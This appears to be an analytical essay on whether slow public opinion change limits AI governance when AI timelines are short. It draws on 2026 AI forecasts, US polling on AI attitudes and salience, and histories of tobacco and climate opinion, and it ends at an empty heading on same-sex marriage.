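# Slow public opinion change as a limit on AI governance when timelines are short

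## Why might public opinion be too slow for AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some measures are modest, such as requiring a company to publish its safety tests, while some proposals are drastic, such as limiting the share of its computing power that a company may use to develop better AI. People who want stricter governance disagree about whom to persuade. Some campaign among voters, while others appeal to legislators and officials or work inside the companies that build the most capable systems. The choice has become more urgent because public opinion has usually changed slowly, and forecasters now expect very powerful AI sooner than they once did.

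The case against relying on the public has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The timeline premise: transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, may be only a few years away.
2. The demand premise: strong governance, meaning binding rules that cost AI companies money or time, needs public demand behind it.
3. The slowness premise: public opinion on large issues changes over decades, as it did on tobacco and climate.
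4. The conclusion: public persuasion will come too late, so effort should go to people who can act sooner.

People have short timelines if they think transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years. The public route to changing AI governance is to change what the wider public thinks, cares about or demands. The elite route is to persuade lawmakers, officials, advisers and other influential people directly. The insider route is to change what AI companies do through their own staff, managers and boards. All three routes ultimately need political will, meaning that the people who make and enforce decisions must be willing to make sacrifices for a policy.

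### Who makes the argument

*Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines* (2024), by Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, comes closest to a full statement of this argument. It asks what people worried about AI should do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, were three years off. Jurkovic argues that the only work that matters is work that must be finished before AGI arrives, since AGI can do the rest. The post's list of important players includes company leaders, safety researchers and the US government. The public appears only as one of several sources of pressure on the government, alongside think tanks and eminent scientists. Jurkovic deliberately left "the AI safety community" off the list, reasoning that outsiders without money, standing or connections will have little leverage. The post advises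 readers to get hired at one of the few places that will have leverage, or to become the person an important player calls with a question.

In November 2026 Jurkovic published a sequel with a much tighter deadline. Jurkovic estimates a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if nobody intervenes, and concludes that in many of the bad cases only a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. Jurkovic thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that cannot produce results by then, and that they should instead try to persuade the companies or lobby California's government. Jurkovic recommends lobbying in Washington only after a major incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

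Jurkovic's plan leaves out mass persuasion. The most natural reason is the premise that public opinion takes decades to change, though neither post states it. Some people in online discussions of AI safety give similar advice for nearly the opposite reason. They expect public opinion to change quickly, but only once AI has destroyed a lot of jobs. They think governments will then legislate in a hurry, so advocates do better to have good policies drafted than to spend the intervening years trying to win people over.

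The argument has a logical problem, because if strong governance requires public demand, and that demand cannot arrive in time, then lobbying officials will not produce strong governance either. The advice to lobby officials instead of persuading the public follows only from a weaker premise, that public demand is the usual source of political will but officials and executives sometimes act without it, or can at least deliver smaller measures worth having. Anyone who defends the conclusion has to defend that premise too.

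Short timelines also cast doubt on legislation and treaties, not only on efforts to change public opinion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on people in the San Francisco Bay Area who have "basically given up on legislation" and on treaties because they expect AI to start improving itself too soon. Their only remaining option is to ask AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which Piper calls "a terrible plan". Hashim replies that Congress can move fast when it wants to and that the states can move faster.

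### How near is transformative AI?

Hardly anyone forecasts transformative AI in exactly the sense given above. Forecasters instead predict different milestones that they expect to lead to it. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away; earlier in the year the figure had been three to five. By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at roughly 50%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026), so their claims are little help in deciding how long a campaign has.

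The most alarming forecasts of late 2026 are based on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR's staff reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the gains could compound. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the chance of that at about one in three.

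The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

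The forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's findings as their biggest single reason for updating, Jurkovic names them as the main one, and Cotra's calculation starts from them. Those findings are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The headline figure varies considerably with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. Still, OpenAI published similar though less dramatic evidence the same month, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next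 year.

The forecasters' record suggests some caution about any single date. The same group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Jurkovic's 2024 post, *Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines*, assumed AGI by the end of 2027. A note added in February 2026 put the median at the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than expected, but by mid-November the median was back at about the end of 2027. A strategy that is right for one of those dates could be badly wrong for the other.

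Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that even after a powerful system exists, it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI found it. Two of them had argued this at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), claiming that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades. They also doubt that AI research is close to automating itself, because they see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers that AI agents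 wrote. Those tests came before METR's investigation, though, and the group plans to repeat them with newer models.

The two camps partly have different deadlines in mind. If the main danger is that a company loses control of a system during development, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection, and governance has to be in place before the company trains that system. If the main dangers come from AI spreading through workplaces, markets and armies, slow adoption by institutions gives the public years to react to what it has seen. So a person can accept the shortest forecasts in this section and still reject the timeline premise in the form the argument needs, if they mainly want governance to prevent the harms that come from AI's spread.

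Uncertainty about when AI will transform society is a reason not to put everything into quick plans. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and that governments give too little attention to the possibility. But he rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and preferred that different people specialise in different horizons. Tsvi goes further in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, arguing that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. An eight-year campaign to change public opinion would be useless if AI transforms society in 2028, but it may be the best option available if that happens in 2040.

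### Attitude and salience

The word "opinion" in the slowness premise is also ambiguous. It can refer to a person's attitude, which is what they say about an issue when asked, such as whether they support regulating AI. It can also refer to salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with others, for example when voting. Suppose a voter tells a pollster that the government should test powerful AI systems before companies release them. In the next election, one candidate supports testing, but she blames that candidate for the price of groceries. She votes for the other candidate, who opposes testing and promises to bring prices down. Her attitude to AI rules is favourable, but the issue has low salience for her. The candidate she voted for wins, and learns that opposing the rules doesn't lose votes like hers.

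To win the vote of someone who already supports AI regulation, campaigners need to make the issue matter more to her, at least enough to decide between candidates she otherwise rates equally. They don't need to change her mind about AI. The United States is roughly in this position, since polls find wide support for regulation but few people rank AI among the country's most important problems. If strong governance lacks public demand, the relevant history is how fast issues become important to voters, and the decades it took to change beliefs about smoking may be poor evidence about that.

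### Four delays in one

"Slow opinion" also conflates four delays, which are the time it takes for attitudes to change, for the issue to become more salient, for a legislature to pass a law, and for the law to take effect. These delays can overlap, since a legislator can draft a bill while hardly anyone is paying attention, but each affects a different part of the argument.

Public opinion might be too slow for AI governance because attitudes can take a long time to change, which is why the histories of past shifts in opinion are long. This delay doesn't apply where most people already hold the attitude that a policy needs.

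The rise of salience matters to both the slowness premise and the demand premise, because a favourable majority that never votes on the issue puts little pressure on anyone. It may also be the least predictable of the four. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem. A warning shot is a focusing event in which AI does limited harm, or nearly does, and so reveals a larger danger. The election forecaster Nate Silver predicted with "medium confidence" in November 2026 that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would very rapidly shift the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable. If Silver is right, when public demand arrives depends less on how fast campaigners can persuade people than on when something goes wrong, which could be next month or after it is too late.

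The time it takes to pass a law matters to the conclusion, because lobbyists face this delay as much as mass campaigns do. Public demand, where it exists, is supposed to shorten it. The delay can be short. On November 18, 2026, California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that recommends giving the state the power to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next day the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on it from January. Hashim thinks such a law could pass early in 2027.

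The wait before a law takes effect determines how early everything else has to be finished. Suppose Congress passed a law in January 2027 that gave AI companies 18 months to prepare. Its requirements would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to have replaced human ones. The timing would be the same whether voters had demanded the law or a few well-placed advisers had arranged it. A company that changes its own policy can skip both legal delays, which is the insider route's clearest advantage in speed.

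## What does the public think about AI, and how much does it weigh with voters?

Most Americans support regulating AI, but far fewer treat it as one of the issues that decide their vote. That smaller group grew quickly during 2026, but its size is hard to measure because pollsters get results from 1% to about 40% depending on how they ask the question. These polls covered only Americans, so they don't measure how voters in Britain or the EU rank AI, or public opinion in China.

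### What people say about AI

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

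The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, according to EconoTimes's *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could reasonably choose "somewhat", so the total doesn't show how many people think catastrophe is likely. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), so much of the concern is not about losing control of AI.

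Quinnipiac's results on policy are more informative. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was favoured by 86% of respondents and opposed by 9%. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These questions at least mention a downside, though it would fall mostly on the companies. Support might have been lower if the pollsters had mentioned higher prices or the loss of a lead over China.

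When Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about AI regulation in general terms in early October, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People who rarely or never use AI were much more likely to be anxious about it than hopeful (58% to 11%), while frequent users were more likely to be hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%). Yet 62% of frequent users also wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. This is some evidence that support for rules will last as more people use AI, though today's frequent users may be people who liked it from the start.

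Navigator also asked people to choose their two biggest concerns. The most common answer, at 44%, was safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. That figure therefore doesn't separate people worried about scams from people worried about extinction. Thirty-five percent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn.

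Small changes in wording can change these numbers a lot. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, published two questions about optimism side by side in early 2026. In its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society, while 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about "the future development" of AI. In the firm's March polling, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job at all. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted some worry that people would not otherwise have reported.

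A single percentage deserves little weight, and comparing percentages from different pollsters is risky. Blue Rose found 57% saying that AI was advancing too fast, against AP-NORC's 64% in September, but Blue Rose let people answer "not sure" and 15% did. The gap may not reflect any change in opinion. The overall direction of opinion is more reliable, because four pollsters using different wording found majorities that wanted slower development or stricter rules.

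### Why polls disagree about salience

Pollsters can measure salience with an open question, which people answer in their own words. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them.

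The alternative is to show people a list of issues. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts to choose the one issue Congress should make its top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). Navigator's national polls let people choose five. Other pollsters have people rate each issue separately, so the same person can call all of them important. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults between October 8 and 12 and had them rate issues twice, once for their own vote and once as priorities for the next Congress. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report the second set of answers in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Gallup also used ratings in October, and its result closest to AI is about the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

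| What people had to do | Poll | Result for AI | Other issues in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue without a list | Pew, July 2026 (Daniller and colleagues) | under 4% | healthcare 5%, economy 29% |
| Choose one issue from a list | Navigator Research, contested districts, May 2026 | 1% | Iran war 2%, government corruption 15% |
| Choose five issues from a list | Navigator Research, national, October 2026 | 21% | healthcare 41%, inflation 61% |
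| Say whether each issue is among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 35% | Iran war 64%, economy 85% |
| Say whether each issue should be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October 2026 (Sanders and Catalini) | about 40%, for new AI laws | Iran war about 70%, cost of living about 80% |
| Say whether each issue is "extremely important" to their vote | Gallup, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 30%, for data-centre construction | Iran war 47% |

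Most of the spread comes from how many issues a person may choose. If everyone chooses one, the percentages add up to 100, and a voter who worries about AI but worries more about rent adds nothing to AI's total. If everyone chooses five, the percentages add up to 500. The average issue on a list of 20 then gets 25%, so AI's 21% in October is close to average. Navigator found it level with crime and taxes. When people rate each issue separately, the percentages have no fixed total, and concern about other issues doesn't lower AI's share.

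A voter who would pick AI from a list of issues may not think of it when a pollster asks an open-ended question. Pew also asked what voters wanted candidates to talk about, which isn't quite the same as what matters most to them.

When a poll asks for a single top priority or has respondents name an issue themselves, a tiny figure doesn't show indifference. In May, with the war against Iran under way, only 2% of the voters Navigator polled in contested districts chose the war as the top priority for Congress, and 1% chose housing. By October, 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll counted the war among the most important issues in their vote. Healthcare got 5% on Pew's open question in July. It got 68% when Pew asked voters between September 28 and October 4 how important particular issues were to their vote, as Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) report in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic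 Voters Are More Engaged*. Changing events and different groups of respondents explain some of these differences, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 60 points.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll used two question formats, which rules out those other explanations. The poll covered 1,765 adults in the five days to November 2, the eve of the midterm elections. Among registered voters, 48% named the cost of living as the top issue in their vote, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration (Lange 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). That leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI. Yet 42% of the same voters said that limiting the construction of data centres for AI was very important or the most important issue. So at least 29% of these voters attached great importance to limiting data centres but were going to vote mainly on something else.

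The labels on a rating scale also matter. Pew found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy "very important" to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of voters called it "extremely important", then misquotes Pew's 84% as if Pew had used that phrase too. A reader could conclude that concern about the economy had risen or fallen by 34 points. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI, since Gallup's 30% for data centres and the 42% from Reuters and Ipsos could describe nearly the same state of opinion.

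The demand premise depends on how many people would vote against a candidate over AI, and none of these questions measures that directly. Ratings probably give far too high a figure, since respondents can call as many issues important as they like. The one-choice questions may give too low a figure, because AI can still decide a vote between candidates who look alike on the cost of living. The true share may be nearer the low end in a normal race and higher in one where the candidates disagree about AI. Navigator's top-five question doesn't settle this either, but its advantage over the others is that Navigator has repeated it.

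### The rise during 2026

In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue Navigator tested rose as much during the year. Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but AI had already gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

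Attitudes changed much less over the same period. The share wanting more regulation rose from 60% in Navigator's December poll to 66% in October. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Meanwhile, the share who considered AI a leading national issue tripled. This counts against the premise that public opinion changes slowly, at least as a general claim. A majority already favoured regulation, and many more people came to treat AI as a priority within months rather than decades.

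That rise from 7% to 21% in ten months is a tripling, or about 1.6 doublings, so the figure doubled about every six months. If the December poll had around 1,000 respondents, chance alone could have moved its 7% by about a point and a half in either direction, so the doubling time could be anywhere from five to eight months.

The share of voters who put AI in their top five issues cannot keep doubling every six months or so. From 21% in October 2026, it would reach 42% in April 2027, pass inflation's current 61% around the end of July, and exceed 100% by mid-December. Growth has to slow well before then, and it is likely to slow early. People have only five choices, so anyone who adds AI has to drop another issue, and many of those who have not yet chosen AI are struggling with prices or medical bills. The people who found it easiest to move AI into their top five have probably done so already.

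The growth wasn't steady. The share rose by half a point a month from December to August, then by five points a month for two months. The doubling time is about a year based on the first period and about two months based on the second, so the six-month figure averages two very different periods. The second period coincided with public warnings about rogue AI agents, and attention that rises with the news can fall when the news changes. AI still wasn't a leading issue in October, when it was 20 points behind healthcare and 40 behind inflation.

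These four readings show that AI's salience can rise by ten points in two months, but not whether it stays high through a quiet spring. That matters to anyone who hopes to pass a law that takes a year to draft and negotiate. A campaign can plan around the majority that has wanted regulation since at least December 2025, but not yet around the extra voters who made AI a priority in September and October.

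People in Congress had little reason to expect the rise. In the spring, the news organisation Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms; 6% included AI or data centres, and 93% included inflation and the cost of living (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). They were roughly right at the time, since Navigator's more generous question produced 7% in December and 11% in August. But if staff still hold that view, legislators will feel less pressure than voters are now ready to apply.

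### Party differences

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. In a September 18–21 poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, the polling firm YouGov reports in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AP-NORC found a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

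The parties are closer on what to do about AI. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. AP-NORC found similar levels of support in both parties for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but Democrats cared more about environmental harm and Republicans cared more about competing with other countries. A Republican legislator who backs safety rules is therefore not defying most Republican voters, at least while the debate is about control and jobs. A bill focused on environmental damage from data centres would start with less bipartisan support.

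Some of the partisan gap in worry may have little to do with AI. In Gallup's midterm poll, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). With an unpopular Republican president in office, Democrats had reason to be alarmed about how the government was handling almost everything. President Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI development, which gives his supporters a reason to play down the danger and his opponents a reason to stress it. If attitudes toward the president drive the gap, it could narrow or reverse when he changes position or leaves office.

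Opinion also differs by age and sex. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more worried than those over 60 about the speed of AI development. In Navigator's poll, women were far more likely to be anxious than hopeful (45% to 21%), while men split almost evenly. The age gap somewhat weakens the electoral pressure, because young Americans vote at lower rates than older ones, especially in midterms.

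Neither party has turned the concern into a clear advantage. In a mid-September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, voters gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead and reported that nearly two-thirds of voters favoured government regulation. Polls that let people reject both parties help explain the conflict. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Most voters seem to have no settled view of which party is better on AI, so small differences in wording or sampling can decide which one appears to lead.

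This limits what even high salience can achieve. A voter who cares most about abortion usually knows which party to support, but one who cares most about AI may have to look up individual candidates' positions, and may find that none of them has one. If a party took a clear position, these voters would have a party to vote for. But that might also repel people in the other party who now favour regulation, which would make the broad agreement in the polls harder to turn into law.

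## How long did opinion take to change on tobacco, climate and same-sex marriage?

American attitudes to smoking, climate change and same-sex marriage changed over decades, which fits the premise that public opinion moves slowly. But the laws changed on a different schedule. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets two years after a lasting majority came to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, then took another 44 years to let a federal agency regulate tobacco. Slow opinion change therefore explains only part of the delay in legislation, which matters for AI because most people already say they want rules.

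### How fast opinion usually changes

Page and Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992), the best-known study of the subject, covers American opinion on policy from the 1930s to 1990. Page and Shapiro had already published their main counts in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988). They found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once in the same words. On 58% of these, opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points, the smallest change they counted as real. Of the 556 real changes they identified, 44% were under ten points and only 13% reached 20 points or more, usually after many years.

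In *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, Barabas objects that a fixed six-point threshold ignores sample size, since a large enough poll can detect a smaller change. This is a fair criticism of the 58% figure, but accounting for it would only add small changes to the count and gives no reason to expect large ones.

*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) measured how fast attitudes changed on 483 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Each question had been asked at least three times over at least ten years. The median attitude changed by 0.24 percentage points a year, and 95% of attitudes changed by less than 0.97 points a year. At these rates, a typical attitude moves a little over one point in five years, and only the fastest 5% move about five points or more.

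One reason for the slow pace is generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views replace them, so opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019) reports that 42% of Americans favoured banning communist books from public libraries in 1972 and only a quarter did by 2019, yet views within each generation had barely changed. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, calls replacement, together with rising education, the most useful single explanation of opinion change. Smith cites an analysis of 39 survey questions in which replacement moved opinion by 13 points on average between 1972 and 1989, or about three-quarters of a point a year. At that rate, replacement would move opinion by less than four points in five years, which is too little to matter if timelines are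 short.

These speeds apply to attitudes. Salience can change much faster. Smith lists responses to the question of what the country's most important problem is among the most volatile series in polling. According to Rosenfeld, the share of people who named civil rights rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and had fallen below 20% by 1965.

### Tobacco

In 1954, four years after medical journals had published strong evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer, two Gallup polls found that 82% and 90% of Americans knew of such reports, but only 39% believed that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the polls that followed. Belief reached 50% in the summer of 1957 and then stalled, at 47% in June 1962 and 53% in July 1963. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on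 public health, published a report on the harms of smoking. Belief was 62% that March, 81% in 1977 and 94% in 1990.

The belief gained 42 points in the 23 years from 1954 to 1977, or about 1.8 points a year. That was very fast by Rosenfeld's measure, even though tobacco is a standard example of slow opinion change. It seems slow because so few people held the belief at first, and because people kept smoking long after they accepted the evidence.

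The tobacco industry worked to keep people from believing that smoking causes disease. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. Hill convinced the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could promote researchers who doubted the link to disease and make the question look open. Smokers who had read about the danger could then also read that scientists disagreed. Belief stalled after 1957, as one would expect if the campaign worked, and about a quarter of people still had no opinion in 1962. But the polls can't show how fast belief would have risen without the campaign.

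The industry also obstructed officials directly. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris used a "sand in the gears" strategy to delay the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. By then hardly anyone doubted that smoking caused cancer, so this delay had little to do with public belief.

Smokers' habits were another obstacle. Gallup found that the share of adults who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972, although by 1972 71% of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The rate then fell steadily, and Gallup's latest figure is 11%. A ban on smoking in offices or restaurants would have required four in ten adults to change a daily habit, and many of them were addicted.

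Support for tobacco policies depended on what they required of people. Marist Poll reports that 62% favoured warning labels in January 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, and Congress required them that year. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Neither measure restricted smoking itself, and restrictions on where people could smoke took much longer. In 1976 a Roper poll found 51% in favour of banning smoking in public places, but when Gallup began asking about this in 2001, only 39% agreed. California Healthline's *Poll* reports that this rose to 59% in 2011. The two pollsters worded the question differently, so support may not have fallen between 1976 and 2001. Minnesota had required separate non-smoking areas in 1975, but no state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars until after 2000. By the end of 2010,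 25 states had done so. Public support and the number of state bans rose together during that decade, and each probably helped increase the other.

The strongest federal tobacco law came last, and without clear public backing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not granted it. President Obama signed the Tobacco Control Act, which did grant it, on June 22, 2009, more than ten years after Congress's first attempts (Krisberg 2009, *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health*). Both houses passed the act by overwhelming majorities, yet Gallup's *Majority Disapproves of New Law Regulating Tobacco* found 52% of Americans against it and 46% for it. Among smokers, 69% were opposed and 28% in favour, according to Adweek.

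A year earlier, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Poll* (2008) had found that 70% of voters favoured the same measure and 73% called its passage an important accomplishment. The second figure comes closest to measuring tobacco's salience, but it comes from a group that was lobbying for the bill. The law passed partly because Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, had come to support it. The public had accepted the science decades before, so the delay over FDA regulation came mostly from the courts, the industry and Congress.

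### Climate

Worry about climate change has fluctuated more than it has grown. Gallup, which first asked about it in 1989, reported that 40% of Americans worried "a great deal" in 2000. Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* gives 26% for 2004, 41% for 2007 and 28% for 2010, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives 25% for 2011, 46% for 2020 and 44% for March 2026. The share who worried either "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was 66% in 2026, below the 72% that Gallup's *Americans' Worries About Global Warming Up Slightly* reports for 2000.

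The national average for belief in the science shows a similar lack of progress, but Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed global warming mainly to human pollution. In 2026, Gallup found that 90% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans did, which widened the gap from 20 points to 62. The fossil fuel industry contributed to this by copying the tobacco companies' methods of casting doubt on the science, as *The Policy Dystopia Model* notes.

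Since 2008, Yale University's climate communication programme and George Mason University have divided Americans into six groups by their views on climate change: the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. The Alarmed grew from 18% of adults in 2008 to about a quarter by the early 2020s. Many of the new Alarmed seem to have come from the Concerned, because the two groups together made up about half the population at both dates. The Dismissive grew slightly. In most years, Yale's surveys have also found that around three-quarters of Americans want the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant, so public support for a climate rule was as broad as support for AI rules is now.

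Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, examined why worry about climate change rose and then fell after 2004. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of public concern. Because pollsters had asked different questions, they used political scientist James Stimson's method, which tracks how the answers to each question change over time and merges those changes into one trend. They then tested whether five things could explain the trend: extreme weather, scientific information reaching the public, media coverage, advocacy groups, and elite cues (the positions politicians take in public).

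Brulle and colleagues found that elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on national opinion about climate change. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. Brulle and Jenkins conclude that education alone is unlikely to raise concern and that communication has to be part of a wider political strategy.

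The study has weaknesses. It covers only 36 quarters over nine years, which is not many for separating influences that rise and fall together, and politicians may talk about climate because voters are already worried. Its finding on weather is also hard to reconcile with later polls. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported unusually warm winters, Gallup found that strong worry had risen by at least five points from the year before. If the main result is right, though, the public route and the elite route are harder to separate, because persuading politicians to speak out is also a way of changing what the public cares about.

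The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, is the main evidence that a large climate law can pass even when the public gives climate low priority. It set aside about $370 billion for energy and climate. Five months later, climate change ranked 17th of 21 priorities for the president and Congress in a Pew survey. Global warming was also near the bottom of Gallup's list of environmental problems in 2008 and, as Mahoning Matters reports, in 2025. The Act passed because Democrats controlled Congress and their voters cared about climate. Since 2017, an average of 69% of Democrats have worried a great deal about it. No Republican voted for the Act, and the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate.

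The 2022 Act is weaker evidence against the demand premise, because most of its climate provisions paid companies and households to adopt clean energy instead of imposing costly rules on them. A bill that would have capped emissions passed the House in June 2009, two years after worry had peaked, but never came to a vote in the Senate. Even the 2022 Act was partly undone in July 2025, when a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of its tax credits. This history suggests that Congress might fund AI safety research with little public pressure, but a limit on the computing power that companies may use looks more like the 2009 emissions cap.

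### Same-sex marriage

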